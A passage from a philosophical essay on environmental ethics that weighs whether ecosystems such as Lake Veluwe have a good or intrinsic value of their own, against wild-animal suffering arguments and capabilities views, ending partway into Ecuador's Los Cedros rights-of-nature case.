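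The philosopher Harley Cahen argued in 1988 that such behaviour is misleading. He thought that having goals could give something interests, but he distinguished a system's goals from the by-products of what its parts do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is what it is for. A traffic jam can last for hours as cars join at the back and leave at the front, but its persistence is a by-product of drivers trying to get through it, not a goal of the jam.

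The usual way to tell goals from by-products in living things is to look at natural selection. Animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The sound of the heartbeat made no difference, so it is a by-product. For lakes to have goals in this sense, selection would have to act on whole communities. For example, lakes that kept themselves clear would have to produce more lakes like themselves than murky lakes did. Cahen pointed out that mainstream biology explains ecosystems by selection among individuals, so the apparent goals of ecosystems are by-products and, in his view, cannot give them moral standing.

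This fits Lake Veluwe well. Bream root in the mud for food, and the cloudy water is a by-product. Stoneworts are a harder case, since clear water helps them grow and selection may have favoured plants that cleared it. But clearing the water would then be a goal of the stoneworts, not of the lake. Morrow similarly notes good reasons to deny that species have proper functions within ecosystems, as organs do within organisms.

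Cahen's argument depends on biological findings, which could change. In laboratories, biologists have bred whole communities of soil microbes by repeatedly starting new pots with soil from the pots where plants grew best. If something similar happened in nature, some communities could have goals of their own. Such selection would be much less likely in a large lake, which exchanges species with its surroundings and has no obvious offspring.

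We can also question whether having goals is enough for having interests. In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Moosavi discusses the objection that if functional organization gives plants interests, it gives them to machines too. Cahen's appeal to selection would exclude machines, but then we need to know why a history of selection matters so much. An exact copy of an oak tree assembled by lightning would have no such history, but drought would presumably still be bad for it.

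Wayne Sumner would exclude plants too, because he thought that nothing can have welfare without a point of view from which its life goes well or badly. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, addresses this challenge to the view that plants and ecosystems have moral standing. If Sumner is right, a plant can be healthy without being better off for it, and showing that lakes can be healthy would not show that anything is good for them.

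### The case for ecosystems as units

O'Neill thinks an ecosystem can flourish without being alive or having goals like an animal's. He observes that the good of a group is not the sum of what is good for each of its members. Being eaten is bad for an animal, but ecosystems often need some animals to be eaten. A workers' cooperative may do well only if its members give up things they want, and an ant colony may do well even though most of its ants die.

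These examples show that a group can have a good that differs from its members' goods, but not that ecosystems do. Ant colonies produce new colonies, so selection can act on them, and the founders of a cooperative give it aims. An ecosystem normally has neither a history of selection nor founders. A lake needs certain things to stay murky, just as it needs something to eat the algae to stay clear.

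The two states make it especially hard to say what is good for Lake Veluwe. If one ecosystem persisted through all the changes, we cannot use its tendency to maintain itself to determine which state was good for it, because it maintained itself in both. But if the clear and murky communities were different ecosystems, then removing the bream destroyed one ecosystem and made room for another, rather than curing a sick one. This problem does not arise for a dog with a fever, which is clearly the same dog after it recovers.

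Ecologists have long disagreed about how unified ecosystems are. Frederic Clements compared a plant community to an organism that grows to maturity, while Henry Gleason thought it was a chance grouping of plants that could live in the same place. Rolston follows Aldo Leopold in taking a middle position, on which an ecosystem is a loose but real community. He also sets out the case against this view, noting that black walnut trees poison their neighbours and that chokecherries feed blackbirds only because the birds spread their seeds. Still, a system can be real and affect its members without having a good of its own. A market affects everyone who trades in it, and we can say which conditions suit the traders, but "good for the market" usually means good for some of them.

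A better defence of ecosystems starts from the claim that organisms are less unified than they look. *How Ecological Collectives Are Morally Considerable* points out that human individuals are themselves ecological collectives, because of the microbes that live in and on them. McShane (2014), in *Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited*, argues that the main argument for granting a good to organisms but not to ecological wholes fails. She thinks this removes an obstacle to the claim that ecosystems have a good, but does not prove it.

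This is a serious reply to anyone who denies that ecosystems can have a good simply because they are made up of many organisms, but it is less effective against Cahen. Most cells in a human body share the same genes and can pass them on only if the body reproduces, so selection has made them work together. Gut bacteria are less closely tied to the body, since they can move to another host, and some will kill the one they have. Corals, which depend on algae living inside their tissues, also blur the boundary. But the existence of borderline cases doesn't make every case borderline, and the bream and stoneworts of Lake Veluwe have far less of a shared future than a coral and its algae.

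On present evidence, it is doubtful that a lake has a good of its own. It can still have value in itself, as a painting can, but people cannot justify preferring the clear lake by saying that clear water is better *for the lake*.

### Why a good would not be enough

Even if Lake Veluwe had a good of its own, and clear water served it, O'Neill's point about greenfly would still apply, so nobody would have to clear the water for that reason alone. O'Neill rejects the principle that we should produce as much objective good as possible, because the flourishing of dictatorships and harmful viruses should not count as an end at all. Williams makes the same point about interests in his remarks about HIV and the sick tree. He adds that even if each member of a species had interests, it would be unclear how the species could have any.

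These examples show that we cannot infer a duty just from the fact that something has a good. They are weaker evidence that the good of mindless things never counts. HIV has killed tens of millions of people, so we could not notice any tiny claim it had. A fairer example would be a harmless microbe at the bottom of the sea. Many people would feel that its flourishing makes no claim on them either, but someone who thinks all life matters a little could reasonably disagree.

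O'Neill tries to connect nature's good with human duties through an analogy with friendship. Friendship requires caring about a friend for their own sake, not only for what one gets back, and it is part of a good human life. O'Neill thinks that caring about other living things and ecosystems for their own sake is also part of a good life, and that the last man lacks this care. On this view, the reason to care about nature is connected with human flourishing, but nature is not just a means to it.

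O'Neill admits that the claim still needs a detailed defence. Some people seem to live well with little interest in nature, though he could say their lives would be richer with it. He also says we should promote the flourishing of many, but not all, living things and ecosystems, so we need some way to choose. The comparison with friendship does not provide one, because people can be devoted to friends who do not deserve it. Someone could be equally devoted to the murky lake and its cyanobacteria, and O'Neill would have to explain why this devotion did not enrich her life.

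## Suffering in the wild as a rival standard

An Atlantic cod can lay several million eggs at a time. If the population stays roughly stable, on average only two of the eggs a female lays in her lifetime become adults. Many of the others never hatch, and most of the young that do soon starve or are eaten. A fisheries biologist who found cod spawning again on an overfished bank would take it as a sign of recovery. The Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta, who uses the cod as his main example in *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), sees such spawning as producing a vast number of short and unpleasant lives.

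Horta judges nature by the experiences of the animals in it. His standard does not depend on human preferences, because starving is bad for a young fish whether or not any human minds. It also avoids the question of whether a lake can be better or worse off, since it applies only to individual animals. But an ecosystem that ecologists call healthy may be terrible by this standard.

### From brood size to misery

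The economist Yew-Kwang Ng set out the argument in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), where he defined an animal's welfare as its total enjoyment minus its total suffering. Ng thought that an animal that avoids starvation and finds a mate probably has positive welfare. But a bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood, and in a stable population only about one daughter per mother survives to breed. Other animals starve, get caught or never manage to mate, and Ng wrote that it is "difficult to imagine a positive welfare for such a life".

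Horta thinks people overlook this because they picture the wrong animals. They imagine adult elephants, whales and tigers, which have few young and look after them. Biologists call such species K-selected, and call species that have many young and give them little care r-selected. The letters come from a standard equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the size of the population, r is the rate at which it can multiply, and K is the largest population its surroundings can support. Growth stops when N reaches K, and after that extra births only lead to extra deaths. Horta admits that many species combine the two strategies, but most invertebrates, fish and amphibians tend to have many offspring, and they far outnumber elephants. He concludes that nature contains much more suffering than happiness.

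This conclusion needs three premises: that many of the young can already feel something when they die, that these young greatly outnumber the survivors, and that dying early is bad enough for all those deaths together to outweigh whatever the survivors enjoy. Biologists have good evidence for the second.

*Against Nature*, a 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Newsletter, applies the argument to conservation. It estimates that about 10¹⁸ arthropods, the group that includes insects and crustaceans, are alive at any time, and that some 300 billion die every second. The essayist thinks that healthier ecosystems probably contain more misery, and so welcomes much of the habitat destruction that conservationists try to prevent. On this view, calling an ecosystem healthy because energy flows through it efficiently is like calling a society healthy without asking how its members are doing.

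### A quantity nobody has measured

Suppose a fish produces 1,000 young. Two survive, with lives worth +100 each in arbitrary units, and 998 die early. If each early death counts as −0.1, the deaths add up to −99.8 and the total is +100.2. If each counts as −0.5, the deaths add up to −499 and the total is −299. The total becomes negative when each early death counts as worse than about −0.2, which is one five-hundredth the size of the value of a surviving life.

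Nobody has measured whether a hatchling's death is worse than that, or measured the +100. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, quotes a review which found that scientists had focused on animals' negative experiences and neglected positive ones. Ng's own illustration gives three survivors +2 each and seven early deaths −1 each, for a total of −1. If each death counted as −0.8, the total would be +0.4.

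Larger broods make the total negative only if enough of the young can feel before they die. Suppose a cod lays two million eggs and two survive with lives worth +100 each. If every egg counts, the total is negative as long as each death is worse than −0.0001, which seems likely. But an egg eaten before it has a working nervous system adds nothing to the total, and it is very uncertain when a fish larva a few millimetres long begins to feel.

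Horta tries to allow for such doubts. He supposes that a million cod in the Gulf of Maine lay two million eggs each, that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one in ten chance that these fish can feel, and that each suffers for just ten seconds. This still gives 200 billion seconds of expected suffering, or about 6,300 years, each time the cod breed. But in a single year, the million adults together live a million years. If the adults enjoy their lives at all, the young must suffer about 160 times as intensely as the adults enjoy themselves for the suffering to outweigh the enjoyment.

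That is possible, since being torn apart may be far more intense than ordinary contentment. Horta also chose low figures on purpose, and he revised them in a later Italian version of the paper because they seemed too moderate. If all the young fish could feel and each suffered for ten minutes, the total would be 3.8 million years of suffering, or half that after allowing for the fact that about half the adults are male and lay no eggs. Horta's example shows that there could be much suffering in the sea, but not that there is more suffering than enjoyment.

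The uncertainty is greater for smaller animals. Ng describes how a frog surrounded by insects may starve if none of them moves, because its brain responds only to small moving objects. He asks whether such an animal might be as mechanical as a calculator, but warns against deciding too quickly, since much human behaviour is automatic too. The uncertainty matters because, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, almost all the expected happiness and suffering in nature belongs to small animals such as minnows and insects.

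*Against Nature* relies on a comparison with people. If a human baby lived for a week and was then eaten alive, nobody would think the week had been worth it, and the essayist would want far more than a week of happy life to make up for such a death. This is some evidence about animal lives, since pain probably functions similarly in many animals. But the amount of happy life required is based on a human being's preferences, and it may not suit a creature that cannot dread its death or miss the years it loses. In The Conversation's *What is life like as a wild animal*, researchers replying to Ng and Horta object that writers on the subject have focused too much on how animals die and too little on the rest of their experiences.

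### Ng's mistake

Ng also had a more technical argument. Enjoyment rewards animals for doing what helps them breed, and suffering punishes them for what does not, but producing either feeling uses up resources. Ng argued that natural selection should favour the largest difference between how success and failure feel for a given cost. Suppose that n animals fail for every one that breeds. A unit of resources spent on making failure unpleasant then has to be spent n times, so it must buy n times as much feeling as a unit spent on rewarding success:

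S′ = nE′

Here S′ is the extra suffering that one more unit of resources would produce, and E′ is the extra enjoyment. Ng assumed that suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce and that both have diminishing returns. He concluded that total suffering must exceed total enjoyment, and called this the Buddhist Premise.

Twenty-four years later, he and Zach Groff published a correction, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). When failure is common, suffering becomes expensive, so each failing animal should suffer less. Whether this outweighs the larger number of failures depends on how fast returns diminish. We can see this by supposing that eight animals fail for each one that succeeds, and counting the successful animal's enjoyment as 1:

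| Feeling bought by C units of resources | Suffering of each failure | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|
| fourth root of C | 1/2 | 4 |
| square root of C | 1/8 | 1 |
| C to the power ¾ | 1/512 | 1/64 |

Returns diminish in all three rows, so each fits Ng's assumptions, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the first. Nobody knows which curve, if any, describes real animals. Groff stresses in a blog post, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), that the correction does not show that enjoyment exceeds suffering, but notes that many writings on the subject had cited the 1995 paper.

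In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), Lukas Gloor warns against putting too much weight on the correction. He grants that an adult mayfly, which lives for a day or two, may gain little from feeling pain when it injures a leg. A sea turtle also has hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor may need its flippers for 50 years or more, so it benefits from learning to protect them. Evolution has no way to delay its capacity for pain until the dangerous first weeks are over. A hatchling may therefore suffer fully when a gull catches it, however likely that death was. Gloor adds that hunger cannot fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. He recommends studying the lives of particular animals, or else staying uncertain.

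### What else could count

Even if we knew that total welfare in an ecosystem was negative, the ecosystem would be bad overall only if nothing besides welfare mattered enough to outweigh this. *Against Nature* asks readers to imagine an orchestra that makes its music by torturing animals, and whose defenders insist that it has intrinsic value and must go on playing. Most readers would shut it down. But this shows only that the music is not worth the torture, and someone could agree while still thinking the music beautiful. A forest also differs from the orchestra because some of its animals, such as elephants, may live well for decades and would lose their lives or homes if it were destroyed.

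The essay also objects that counting biodiversity makes the value of beetles in a cave depend on whether the same species lives anywhere else. This objection again relies on Moore's requirement that a thing's intrinsic value depend only on its internal properties. Anyone who thinks a breeding pair of geese mattered more when the species was nearly extinct already rejects that requirement. A better objection uses the Pareto principle, which says that a change that is good for everyone is good overall. A person who values ecosystems for their own sake may have to oppose a change that would benefit every human and every animal. That is uncomfortable, but it follows from valuing anything besides welfare. The same problem arises for someone who would be sorry if the only copy of a great symphony burned, even if nobody would ever have played it and the fire kept people warm.

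People who care only about welfare may not accept the sum either. Horta points out that egalitarians, and others who give priority to the worst off, would help those who suffer badly even if that left animals that are doing well somewhat worse off. They might think the two happy fish, at +100 each, do nothing to make up for the other 998, so a total of +100.2 would not make the ecosystem good.

### Respect for wild lives

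Animals usually struggle to stay alive, but this is weak evidence that their lives are worth living to them, because natural selection would produce the struggle in any case. Another way to take wild lives seriously is to ask not only how much an animal enjoys and suffers, but also whether it has the chance to live in the way characteristic of its kind.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a view like this in an essay in The New York Review of Books, drawn from her book *Justice for Animals* (2023). She thinks two things matter for each creature, its suffering and its chances to be active in various ways. She gives two reasons for leaving wild animals alone but considers both limited: people do not know what would happen if they intervened, and they should respect an animal's way of life. She argues that a government does not insult its citizens by providing health insurance,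 and that a warden who lets animals starve out of respect for their independence treats them as if they did not matter.

Animals also need places to flourish. An environmental philosopher writing in The Conversation uses Nussbaum's view to defend Bukit Barisan Selatan, a national park in Sumatra. If coffee plantations replaced its forest, the planet would be fine, but the rhinos, tigers and slow lorises would lose their home. This reason for protecting the forest does not depend on human preferences, but it gives the forest only instrumental value.

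Nussbaum has no attachment to untouched wilderness. She praises a bird sanctuary outside Wellington, New Zealand, where a high fence keeps out rats and cats but lets the birds fly away. She is more cautious about intervening against predators. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has speculated about engineering predation out of existence. Nussbaum replies that this would show no respect for most predators and would cause chaos as other populations grew, but she also denies that antelopes exist to be food.

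Nussbaum's view partly avoids the argument from numbers because she does not think insects are sentient enough for questions of justice to arise. Young fish are a harder case for her view, if they can feel. On a bank where a few hundred cod flourish, millions of their young never get the chance to, and protecting the bank for the adults' sake produces more of those young. Newbrook, in *Justice, Environment and Virtue in Martha Nussbaum’s Capabilities Approach*, remarks that she seems to have committed people to "policing nature", which many environmentalists would oppose.

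None of this implies that people should destroy ecosystems. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen agrees with Horta that most sentient wild animals have bad lives, but he thinks the few that reach maturity probably have good ones, and he rejects habitat destruction because there are moral limits on harming some to spare others. A reader of *Against Nature* argued that if a young Martian looked at the earth for five minutes, decided that humans seemed miserable and wiped us out for our own good, we would want to say that he should have looked for longer. Horta himself suggests feeding animals in hard winters, treating their diseases and doing more research.

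### Sagoff's divorce

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff anticipated this conflict in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (1984). He started from Singer's view that people ought to relieve animal suffering wherever they reasonably can. Most of that suffering is in the wild, so Sagoff proposed turning national parks into farms. Starving deer could grow fat in feedlots, surplus grain laced with contraceptives could reduce the number of young that die, and birds could eat soya protein shaped like worms instead of real ones. He said it did not matter to him whether readers took this seriously. Environmentalists would have to treat the proposal as proof that Singer's view is absurd, while supporters of animal liberation would have to treat it as a reasonable plan.

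Sagoff thought that appealing to rights would not help. Leopold judged actions by whether they help keep the community of living things intact, stable and beautiful, and by that rule most individual animals are expendable. But rights belong to individuals, and a whale does not gain any when its species becomes rare. Tom Regan had suggested that if people respected the rights of every animal, the community would be preserved. Sagoff replied that this was a question of fact, and that natural selection operates regardless of individuals' rights.

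Sagoff's conclusion that nobody could be both an environmentalist and an animal liberationist is too strong. People often hold values that can conflict, such as honesty and kindness, and weigh them case by case. The two movements can also agree about factory farming, which is cruel to animals and takes up land that could be forest. Dale Jamieson disagreed with Sagoff in a reply titled *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic* (1997). Sagoff also dismisses as a platitude the more modest view that people should not be cruel to animals but need not rescue them from one another. That view is more than a platitude if it condemns the way most meat is produced. But he is right that concern for individual animals gives no general reason to preserve ecosystems, and sometimes gives a reason to change them drastically.

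Horta says that most people who put ecosystems before individuals stop doing so when the individuals are human. They would shoot deer to save a forest, but not people. If their only reason for shooting the deer is that the whole matters more than its members, they need to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to people. They could say that people have rights that deer lack, but then they have to explain why, and the Routleys' list of failed criteria suggests that this will not be easy.

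Suppose cod return in large numbers to the Gulf of Maine. An ecologist may call this good because the species is back in its place in the food web. Horta may call it bad because many of the young fish will suffer and die, and Nussbaum would ask how many of the cod get to live as cod do. All three can set human preferences aside and still disagree, so anyone who rejects those preferences as the measure of an ecosystem's value still has to argue for another measure. Accusations of bias will not settle which measure is right. *Against Nature* says that people value nature because it is pretty and wildlife films have taught them to love it, but an ecologist could answer that people focus on pain because it is the part of a fish's life they find easiest to imagine.

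## The Conguillío Statement and what a claim of intrinsic value can settle

In February 2024 a group of ecologists met for five days in Conguillío National Park, Chile, to discuss what their profession owes to nature. Thirty-three people, including a few from the humanities and social sciences, signed the resulting document. *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, by Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues, lists the responsibilities ecologists have as researchers, teachers, officials and campaigners. One that applies in every role is to "consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems" and to acknowledge that these ecosystems, like all living organisms, need space and resources "to thrive".

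The signatories do not explain what intrinsic value is or why ecosystems have it. They complain that Western societies tend to protect ecosystems only for their immediate usefulness, and that nobody listens to people who see intrinsic value in all ecosystems. They also tell ecologists to "explicitly distinguish between opinion and scientific knowledge", but do not say whether their own claim about intrinsic value is opinion or scientific knowledge.

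Ecologists had been making the claim for decades. As Morrow notes, the American biologist Michael Soulé made it a founding assumption of conservation biology in 1985, and governments put it into the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992. Soulé thought the field rested on several value judgements, including that the diversity of organisms is good and that it has intrinsic value whatever its uses. He conceded that nobody could test or prove that diversity is good. The Convention mentions intrinsic value at the start of its preamble, but a preamble imposes no obligations, and a later article affirms that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources. A government can therefore accept that biodiversity has intrinsic value and still license a mine.

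When Arnillas and colleagues revised the Statement, they kept the sentence about intrinsic value but changed the text around it. They had first described natural ecosystems as those that humans do not control. In the revision, they ask ecologists to care for all ecosystems, including cities, so it is unclear whether Lake Veluwe, which engineers made and people still manage, is one of the "natural" ecosystems with intrinsic value. The journal version, *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises* (Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on the idea of care. Arnillas and colleagues mention the nurse-patient relationship and say that good carers must recognize what the recipient needs. But a nurse can judge a patient's needs by what is good for the patient, and it is doubtful that a lake has a good of its own.

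### A modest claim and a strong one

Jonathan Newman, an ecologist at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, thought the signatories had taken too much for granted. He first argued bluntly, in *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!* (2025), that giving ecosystems a value independent of human-centred ethics would not work unless people were prepared to abandon that ethics. He is more cautious in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments* (2026 version), where he says that he too has a strong intuition that ecosystems ought to matter in their own right. He concludes there that intrinsic value should serve "as a topic of argument, not as a premise of policy".

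Newman thinks the claim of intrinsic value can be modest or strong. The modest claim is that some people and communities value ecosystems for their own sake. This is plainly true, but he thinks it gives only limited reasons to protect ecosystems, because those reasons depend on people's attitudes. On the modest claim, destroying an ecosystem, like destroying a painting, would wrong only the people who love it.

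The strong claim is that ecosystems have value whatever anyone thinks of them, and that this value creates duties. These duties would bind even people who do not care about ecosystems, apply in the same way to similar cases, and override considerations such as self-interest. If the claim were true, it could determine what a mining company must do. But Newman thinks nobody has given it enough support. He cites "Hitchens' razor", the rule that we may dismiss without evidence any claim made without evidence.

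This leaves out some possibilities. Newman distinguishes being valuable for its own sake from having moral standing, but he also writes that if something has objective intrinsic value, destroying it wrongs the thing itself, which does not follow. Moore thought in 1903 that the beautiful world was objectively better than the heap of filth, but he did not think anyone could wrong a sunset. Similarly, a reef might give everyone a reason to protect it, including people with no interest in reefs, although nobody could wrong it. That reason might be fairly weak. Someone who makes this intermediate claim still has to defend it and answer Svoboda's doubts about evidence, but she has less to prove than Newman suggests.

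### The argument that ecosystems have no welfare

Newman considers whether ecosystems could have objective value on the same grounds as human beings. Philosophers have explained the value of humans by their ability to reason, ability to feel, interests, continuing mental lives or capacity to flourish. On all these accounts, he says, what has value is something whose life can go better or worse. An ecosystem has no consciousness, interests or unified welfare. Like a boiler, it can function well or badly, but nobody thinks a breakdown is bad for the boiler.

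Newman finds the word "thrive" in the Statement revealing. If the signatories mean that things can go well for an ecosystem, they are treating it as a subject with welfare and need to explain how it can be one. If they mean only that it keeps working, they have said nothing about its value. The two stable states of Lake Veluwe support his point.

Newman also rejects several shorter arguments. He argues that an ecosystem does not inherit value from its plants and animals, since a whole can lack properties that its parts have. He also rejects Rolston's view that an ecosystem has value for its own sake because it produces valuable organisms. Rarity may strengthen a reason to protect something already valuable, but Newman thinks it creates no value by itself. These objections seem right. His argument about naturalness is less convincing. He says naturalness cannot make an ecosystem valuable because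 it is a purely descriptive fact, and no such fact entails a conclusion about value. But an animal's ability to feel pain is also a descriptive fact, and Newman accepts that sentience plausibly gives animals intrinsic value. If sentience can support a claim of value without entailing it, he needs a different reason to reject naturalness.

The argument about welfare therefore rules out one explanation of why ecosystems matter. It would show that ecosystems have no value for their own sake only if nothing without welfare could have such value. Anyone who values a great painting for itself already rejects that assumption.

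### Whether widespread belief makes a difference

Newman's modest claim is about what Morrow calls weak intrinsic value, but she thinks it can support more than he allows. She starts with features that suggest biodiversity is worth valuing for itself, such as its beauty, its complexity and the difficulty of replacing it. She then argues that many people, including biologists, sincerely believe biodiversity has intrinsic value, and that when many people believe this about something, society should act as if it were true, provided that a further condition holds, which Morrow calls Principle X. This condition has to exclude cases in which people value something vile. For example, some people in the large crowds that once attended public hangings may have valued the spectacle for its own sake.

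She offers several versions of the condition. In one, the belief must reflect well on the people who hold it, and she thinks valuing biodiversity shows compassion, curiosity and good taste. But this will persuade only people who already agree that biodiversity is worth caring about. Someone who disagrees will see valuing it as harmless sentimentality, like a man's devotion to his old car.

Another version appeals to moral caution. Morrow argues that we may make a serious moral mistake if we treat biodiversity as worthless and it has value, whereas protecting it when it has none may cause practical hardship but wouldn't be wrong. She compares this with giving animals that might be sentient the benefit of the doubt. But hardship can involve a wrong. A family that loses its land to a nature reserve has suffered an injustice if there was nothing there worth protecting, and the money spent on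 the reserve could have paid for vaccines. If Horta is right about young cod, protecting more wildlife might even be the more serious mistake.

Morrow replies that people who accept the value of biodiversity can still consider what it costs to protect, while people who deny it exclude a possible value from the start. That is a good reason to give biodiversity some weight, but it does not determine how much. If only weak intrinsic value is at stake, it is also hard to see what mistake we would be guarding against. Weak intrinsic value creates no direct duties, and a subjectivist can accept it. On a simple subjectivist view, I can find out whether biodiversity is valuable to me by examining my own attitudes, so there is no hidden fact to be cautious about. Caution makes more sense if biodiversity might have objective value, but Morrow introduced the weak sense to avoid that argument.

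Her appeal to fairness is better. Public authorities already listen to people who care about a place because of its religious meaning, its history or the money they could make from it. Morrow thinks it would be unfair to exclude people who value biodiversity for itself unless there were a strong moral objection to their attitude. To critics who say such values are too hard to measure, she answers that leaving them out would be like eliminating voters to make the counting simpler. Still, a council can take account of pilgrims who believe a mountain is holy without deciding whether it is. Fairness gives people who value biodiversity a say, but their preferences, though unselfish, are still human preferences, and their influence will presumably depend on how many they are and how strongly they feel.

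This also limits what the modest claim can establish about the future. The philosopher Donald Maier objects that people who grow up with less biodiversity will adapt their values and not miss what has gone. Morrow answers that people who grow up with plenty of biodiversity would come to value that instead, so the argument supports whatever we choose to do. She is right that his argument gives us no reason to let species die out, but if value depends on the attitudes of the people alive at the time, it gives us no reason to save them for later generations either.

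### How many people believe it

In her argument, Morrow assumes that belief in intrinsic value is widespread. As evidence, she cites her conversations with acquaintances and students, an unpublished survey of conservation biologists by Stefan Linquist, and international documents such as the Convention. The documents are weak evidence, since diplomats may accept a phrase because it places no burden on their governments.

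To look for common ground among ecologists, Arnillas and colleagues examined the websites of 73 professional societies and found that 42 included conservation, sustainable management or something similar in their missions. They also held workshops at conferences in Brazil, Britain, the United States and Argentina, with more than 200 participants in all. At every conference, participants identified taking care of nature as a core professional value. This is not surprising, because ecologists who were not interested in the subject could attend other sessions. It also does not show that the participants accept intrinsic value, since a person can take care of a forest for the sake of her grandchildren.

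In 2019, Chris Sandbrook and colleagues published a much larger survey of 9,264 conservationists in 149 countries, which found a wide range of views rather than two opposed camps. But conservationists are not typical of the public, and any survey's results depend on its wording. If a pollster asks whether nature has value in itself, a person may say yes because she loves nature, because she thinks it would be valuable even if nobody loved it, or because saying no sounds callous. The pollster would do better to ask whether losing a remote forest would still be bad if nobody ever minded, and then what the respondent would give up to prevent it. The answers would help test Morrow's premise about what people believe.

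### What deserves to be loved

McShane (2007), in *Why Environmental Ethics Shouldn't Give Up on Intrinsic Value*, interprets "intrinsic value" in a way that avoids Newman's choice. In the sense she defends, a thing has intrinsic value if it deserves an attitude such as love, respect or awe, which involves valuing the thing itself and not just what it provides. She sets aside the senses that concern moral standing, internal properties or independence from valuers.

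An attitude can benefit the person who holds it even if its object does not deserve it. McShane imagines a boss who can tell what her employees think of her and fires those who do not admire her. An employee who needs the job has an excellent reason to admire the boss, but that does not make the boss admirable. McShane makes the same objection to followers of Norton's approach who say that people should value nature for its own sake because doing so is good for them. She compares this to offering someone five dollars to be in awe of something.

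People often think that others value things in the wrong way. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, valued money for itself and people for their usefulness. Readers conclude that he was mistaken, not merely that his tastes were unusual. McShane thinks people can make similar mistakes about nature. The writer David James Duncan described falling in love with the Blackfoot River in Montana and grieving when silt from deforested land destroyed much of its ecosystem. If the river deserved love, then someone who saw it only as a supply of water was missing something, whether or not he cared.

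This is stronger than saying that Duncan happened to love the river. But it does not imply that anyone could wrong the river, or that its value came before everything else. McShane insists that intrinsic value is not absolute value. She borrows Dale Jamieson's example of a man hanging by a thread high above a river. The man rightly cares more about the thread than about his stamp collection, although he values the stamps for themselves and the thread only because it holds him up.

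McShane does not say what makes a river deserve love, though she recognizes that a complete theory would have to explain which properties make a thing deserve each attitude. Until someone explains this, a developer can reply that the river does not deserve love. McShane also leaves open whether anything could deserve love in a world without valuers, so she does not settle the dispute between realists and their opponents.

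Even if a thing deserves such an attitude, people may not have to protect it. A hurricane deserves awe, but we would stop one if we could. McShane points out that different attitudes call for different treatment. A museum is right to keep the *Mona Lisa* behind plastic and prevent it from changing, but it would be terrible to treat a daughter like that. An ecosystem could call for either kind of treatment. Many heaths would turn into woodland if people or grazing animals didn't remove the young trees. A warden who is sure that her heath deserves to be valued for itself still has to decide whether to cut down the birches.

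### A forest reserve and the people who live in it

Newman's main practical example is a large rainforest that a government has made a strict reserve because of its intrinsic value. An Indigenous community has lived there for generations. *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, a slightly earlier version of Newman's paper, describes how the community's members clear small plots, hunt, and gather plants for medicine and ceremonies. They regard the forest as their home and their ancestor. The reserve's managers now ban clearing and restrict hunting to keep the forest as undisturbed as possible.

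The forest's value may require the ban, but the community's welfare and cultural survival seem to require lifting it. The managers cannot decide what to do just from knowing that both the forest and the people have intrinsic value. Newman concludes that anyone who claims ecosystems have intrinsic value must also explain how to resolve such conflicts. The forest's value makes little difference if human interests always take priority, and if they don't, we need to know which interests can be overridden and why.

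But the conflict would be just as difficult if the forest had no value of its own. If the managers had introduced the ban only because the forest supplies clean water to a city of two million people, the community's way of life would conflict with the health of other people, and knowing that all humans have intrinsic value would not help the managers decide. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient reveals a plan to hurt someone. They have to weigh confidentiality against another person's safety, and no formula covers every case, but nobody concludes from this that confidentiality is worthless.

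Newman partly accepts this. He says practical reasoning can sometimes resolve conflicts between values, and claims only that intrinsic value does not resolve them by itself. Morrow makes the same point about people, since nobody expects their intrinsic value to settle most dilemmas between them. Demanding a complete rule of priority would therefore count against human values as well. It is more reasonable to ask for some guidance about clear cases, which people can give. Morrow says that if a museum catches fire, we should rescue the visitors before the paintings, and that we can rank the paintings by their rarity and cultural importance. Eckersley's proposal to compare needs would probably let the community hunt for food but stop a company from clearing the same land for a golf course. Vital human needs would then always come first, but the forest's value would still make a large difference.

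Conflicts involving ecosystems do have a difficulty of their own, because a forest cannot negotiate or refuse compensation, as the community could with the city. Someone has to speak for the forest, and that person may mistake her own preferences for what it requires. Planning tools can hide this problem. The Nature Futures Framework, adopted by the international biodiversity panel IPBES, places instrumental, intrinsic and relational values (those concerning people's relationships with nature) at the corners of a triangle. The diagram makes it look as though there is always a compromise somewhere in the middle, but *Conceptualizing Irreconcilable Disagreements in the Nature Futures Framework* (Woodhouse, 2026) is about disagreements that people cannot reconcile.

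The community probably values the forest for its own sake at least as much as the reserve's managers do. If its members have hunted and cleared plots there for centuries, they have helped to make the forest what it is, and banning these activities would change it. Intrinsic value gives no reason to prefer a forest without people. A similar dispute arose in the Ecuadorian Amazon after the environment ministry declared the Cuembí Triangle a protected forest. The order restricted Indigenous communities' housing, food, customs and use of ancestral land, and part of the complaint was that the ministry had not consulted them. Consulting them might not have produced agreement, but it would have helped to show whether the restrictions were necessary.

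### Los Cedros

In 2021 judges in Ecuador had to decide whether a forest's value was grounds for stopping a mine. Los Cedros is a cloud forest in the north-west of the country and a habitat of the critically endangered brown-headed spider monkey. The national government had allowed mining companies to explore there, and the local government of Cotacachi went to court to stop them.

Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature a right to respect for its existence and for the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles. Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could drive species to extinction or destroy ecosystems. According to a document from Ecuador's Constitutional Court, a provincial court upheld part of Cotacachi's claim in June 2019 because the authorities had not properly consulted people near the project. It rejected the part about nature's rights because Los Cedros,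 though officially called a "protective forest", was not legally a protected area.

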